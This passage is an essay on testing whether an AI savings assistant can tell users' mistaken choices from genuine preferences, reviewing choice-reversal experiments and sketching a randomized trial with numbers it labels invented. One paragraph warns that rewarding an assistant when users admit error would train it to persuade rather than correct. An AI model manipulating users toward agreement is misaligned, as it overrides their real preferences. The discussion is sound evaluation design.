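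People ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But urgency had no measurable relationship with the emails they had picked, while effort had a correlation of 0.597. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, slightly fewer than the 58.9% predicted by a rule that weighted them equally. Weighting the factors by people's behaviour predicted 61.3%. None of these rules did much better than always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time.

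People's explanations also depended on when they gave them. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. The later answers covered more themes, which may account for part of the increase. An assistant should probably ask about a particular refusal when it happens, rather than for a general account of the user's priorities months later.

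Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys. This makes sense for predicting when people will ask for help, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the better guide to what they value. Someone who says urgent emails matter most and then picks the laborious ones may have misdescribed their preference or failed to act on it. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody measured whether the help would have been useful.

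### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by using tasks with known right answers, like Bernheim and colleagues' risk-free choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes another such test, by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi. People said how much they would pay today for $24 in 15 days, and how much for $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily. The two are worth almost the same amount, so anyone who values them very differently has misjudged at least one.

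This kind of test can show whether an assistant notices bad arithmetic. But if every item contains a mistake, an assistant that labels everything a mistake gets a perfect score, so researchers also need to include choices that reflect real preferences. They could set up a game with real payments that copies the savings example, and privately tell half the players that they have a 50% chance of getting a bill that costs an extra $1,000 if their money is tied up. That is an average loss of $500, more than the $400 in interest, so those players should refuse the 4% account. The other players get no bill but read a confusing description that makes the account sound as if it locks money away. The assistant sees the refusals, asks whatever questions it likes, and labels each refusal as an error or a preference. The researchers can then count how often it dismissed a genuine reason or missed a misunderstanding.

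An assistant that did badly at this game would be unfit to judge real savers, but one that did well might still be unfit. A player can read the reason for a choice off a card, whereas a real user may have only a vague unease about the bank. Researchers also can't plant a mistake unless they agree on what the mistake is, so the game can't test disputed cases such as procrastination.

### Letting people reconsider

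Another approach is to explain to people what is odd about a choice, let them choose again, and count the first choice as a mistake if they change it. Savage treated his own change of mind this way. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried it on 29 people facing a version of the Allais paradox. After each person read an argument for the answer they had not given, most still broke Savage's rule. The choices were hypothetical, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that more recent experiments that meet modern standards support the finding.

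*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes an experiment with 110 people, mostly students. The researchers first asked them whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should get A rather than C. About 85% of people wanted each rule. The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when faced with them. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and the rules they had selected, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

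People might go along with any rule an experimenter shows them, so the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as giving C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. About 10% of people selected these absurd rules. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people responded in other ways, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule.

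| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Whoever picks A from A, B and C should pick A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Whoever prefers A to B and B to C should pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
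| Mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six absurd rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes. But people also changed 20% of the choices that conflicted with an absurd rule. People who select an absurd rule may be unusually confused, so a fairer comparison uses only people who selected both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule 40% of the time and the absurd one 19% of the time. The sensible rules had some appeal, but compliance or confusion may account for nearly half of the changes made to fit them.

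An online version with 500 people tested only the rule about mixing in a third lottery. When people's choices conflicted with the rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was also 31% for the opposite rule. Since a nonsensical explanation changed people's minds just as often, these changes are poor evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

Refusing to change a choice is also poor evidence that it reflects a preference. The most popular rule, which 90% of people selected, was to pick the lottery with the better chance of paying more than any given amount. Yet people left about half of the conflicts between their choices and this rule unresolved. Some probably didn't follow the explanation, and others may have been tired. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the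 last.

#### How the question is asked

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules. It showed ordinary rules alongside absurd ones, which could make the ordinary ones look wise, and only people who had selected a rule and then broken it could revise their choices. In the new version, 237 people saw four sensible rules, neutrally called "choice assistants", and everyone could revise all the relevant choices. The researchers also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. For example, one lottery had better odds overall but paid nothing on exactly the numbers where the other paid €30, so people might avoid it for fear of regret.

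In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, those in the second and third rows of the table. They suggest that people may not recognize when they have broken a more complicated rule, even when someone points it out. About a quarter of the response patterns were violations that the researchers could clearly classify, and of these, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The two experiments used different lotteries and definitions, so we can't tell which change in the design mattered most.

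To check whether people change their answers just because someone asks, Benjamin and colleagues had 596 students make hypothetical retirement investments and then reconsider pairs of choices, about half of which were already consistent. Students who attended two sessions revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. They didn't accept every principle, though, and in every round they still let what might have happened instead affect their choices.

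Even if a user changes a choice after reading an assistant's explanation and keeps the change, that doesn't prove the earlier choice was wrong, because the explanation may have persuaded the user to want something else. If developers rewarded an assistant whenever users agreed that they had been mistaken, they would train it to persuade users, whether or not its explanations corrected a misunderstanding.

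### What people endorse later

An assistant could instead ask users later whether its judgement was right. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers people's motives from several days of computer screenshots. Nine people rated the accuracy of its inferences on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.30, compared with 1.72 for an existing system that mostly described what people did.

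One person in a later test read that cooking with friends competed with his research and that this was bad for him. He agreed that the two competed but denied that this was a problem, though only after asking himself, "do I have a problem?" Similarly, a savings user could agree that refusing costs $400 a year but deny that it is a mistake. An assistant should therefore ask separately whether the user accepts the facts and whether they consider the choice a mistake. It should also remember that a confident verdict can make people doubt a choice they were happy with.

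The timing of the question matters too. Another participant found several inferences inaccurate because the system's observations of her came only from spring break. A user who has just paid an unexpected bill may be glad to have kept the cash, but may regret it a month later when the interest statement arrives.

A user's later approval shows that they find the result acceptable. But choosing an option can make people like it more, so an interview with a user who is pleased with the 4% account can't show whether they would have been equally pleased with the old one.

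### Randomized advice

Researchers can make that comparison across a group by giving advice to some users at random and following everyone. If the two groups are large enough, any later difference between them is probably due to the advice. This measures how advice affects people's lives as well as their opinions, and the two effects can differ. At Penda's clinics, for example, AI Consult seemed to reduce errors but not treatment failures.

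The difficulty is choosing which outcome to measure. Benjamin and colleagues describe interviews in which Zhang and Abaluck helped Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, find the cheapest plan for their prescription drugs. Few wanted to switch. Some said that someone else, such as a relative, had chosen their plan. Others were satisfied enough with their plan and feared that a new one would be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen. Researchers who measured only cost would count all of these people as mistaken.

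A trial also measures only the average effect of advice, so to test an assistant's labels, researchers have to compare that effect between users the assistant considers mistaken and users it doesn't.

### A trial for the savings assistant

Suppose 4,000 users have each declined the 4% account at least three times and agree to join a study of savings advice. The study tests for one kind of error, misunderstanding the offer, because accurate information can correct that misunderstanding.

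Before anyone contacts the users, the assistant labels each one's refusal as a misunderstanding or not. The researchers store the labels where nobody can alter them and write down how the labels will be scored. Otherwise, they could easily see that a user later accepted and decide that the refusal had always looked like a mistake.

The researchers then randomly split the users under each label into two equal groups. One group gets a message stating the interest rate, what it comes to in dollars, how quickly users can withdraw the money, whether it is insured, and what the paperwork involves. The message recommends neither account, and its author doesn't know the labels. It includes two questions to check that the user has understood it. The control group gets a message of the same length, also with two questions, that says only that the offer is still open. This accounts for people who accept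 just because someone has contacted them again.

The researchers also send the facts to some people who already use the 4% account. This follows the check that Benjamin and colleagues ran on consistent choices. If many of them moved their money back, the message would be unsettling people as well as informing them.

Six months later, interviewers who don't know the labels contact all the users in both groups. They record where each user's money is, including any transfers made without the assistant, and whether they have paid penalties or had to borrow. They also ask whether each user would make the same choice again. A user counts as having changed their mind only if they accepted the account, kept the money there and would do so again. The control group then gets the facts too, since six months without interest can cost each of them $200.

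The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Assistant's label | Users in each group | Changed their minds after getting the facts | Changed their minds in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 500 | 225 (45%) | 25 (5%) | 200 (40%) |
| Not a misunderstanding | 1,500 | 210 (14%) | 60 (4%) | 150 (10%) |

The facts changed the minds of about 200 of the 500 users whom the assistant considered mistaken, so the other 300 or so look like false positives. They also changed the minds of about 150 of the 1,500 whom it considered not mistaken, and those look like missed errors. With groups of this size, chance could move the estimate of false positives by about 24 users in either direction and the estimate of missed errors by about 30.

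The researchers should report the two kinds of failure separately, because a single accuracy score wouldn't distinguish them. This assistant was right about 1,550 of 2,000 users, or 77.5%. An assistant that never suspected a misunderstanding would have been right about 1,650, or 82.5%, without helping any of the 350 who had misunderstood.

These estimates are rough. A user who still misunderstands the account after reading the message would look like a false positive, so the researchers should separately list users who answered the questions incorrectly. Two questions won't catch every false belief, though. The facts may also put off some people who would otherwise have accepted, which would make the differences too small. The trial can't show which of the 225 users would have changed their minds anyway.

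The results would still help the assistant decide how to act. If 40% of the refusals it labels as misunderstandings really are, then under the costs assumed earlier it could justify moving the money unless the user objects, which requires 24%. It would also have to confirm that the user has seen the notice. It could not justify moving the money without asking, which requires 75%. Even among the other users, a 10% chance that a refusal is a mistake is enough to justify a reminder or a question.

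Procrastination would need a separate trial, in which users receive a pre-filled form instead of the facts. That trial would be harder to score, because users who had been putting off the paperwork would sign the form, and so would users who had reasonably decided that the paperwork wasn't worth doing for $400. It would be better for the interviewers to ask, before sending the form, whether users mean to switch, because people's memories of their intentions may change once the money has moved. It would also be better to decide in advance whether an unfulfilled intention counts as an error.
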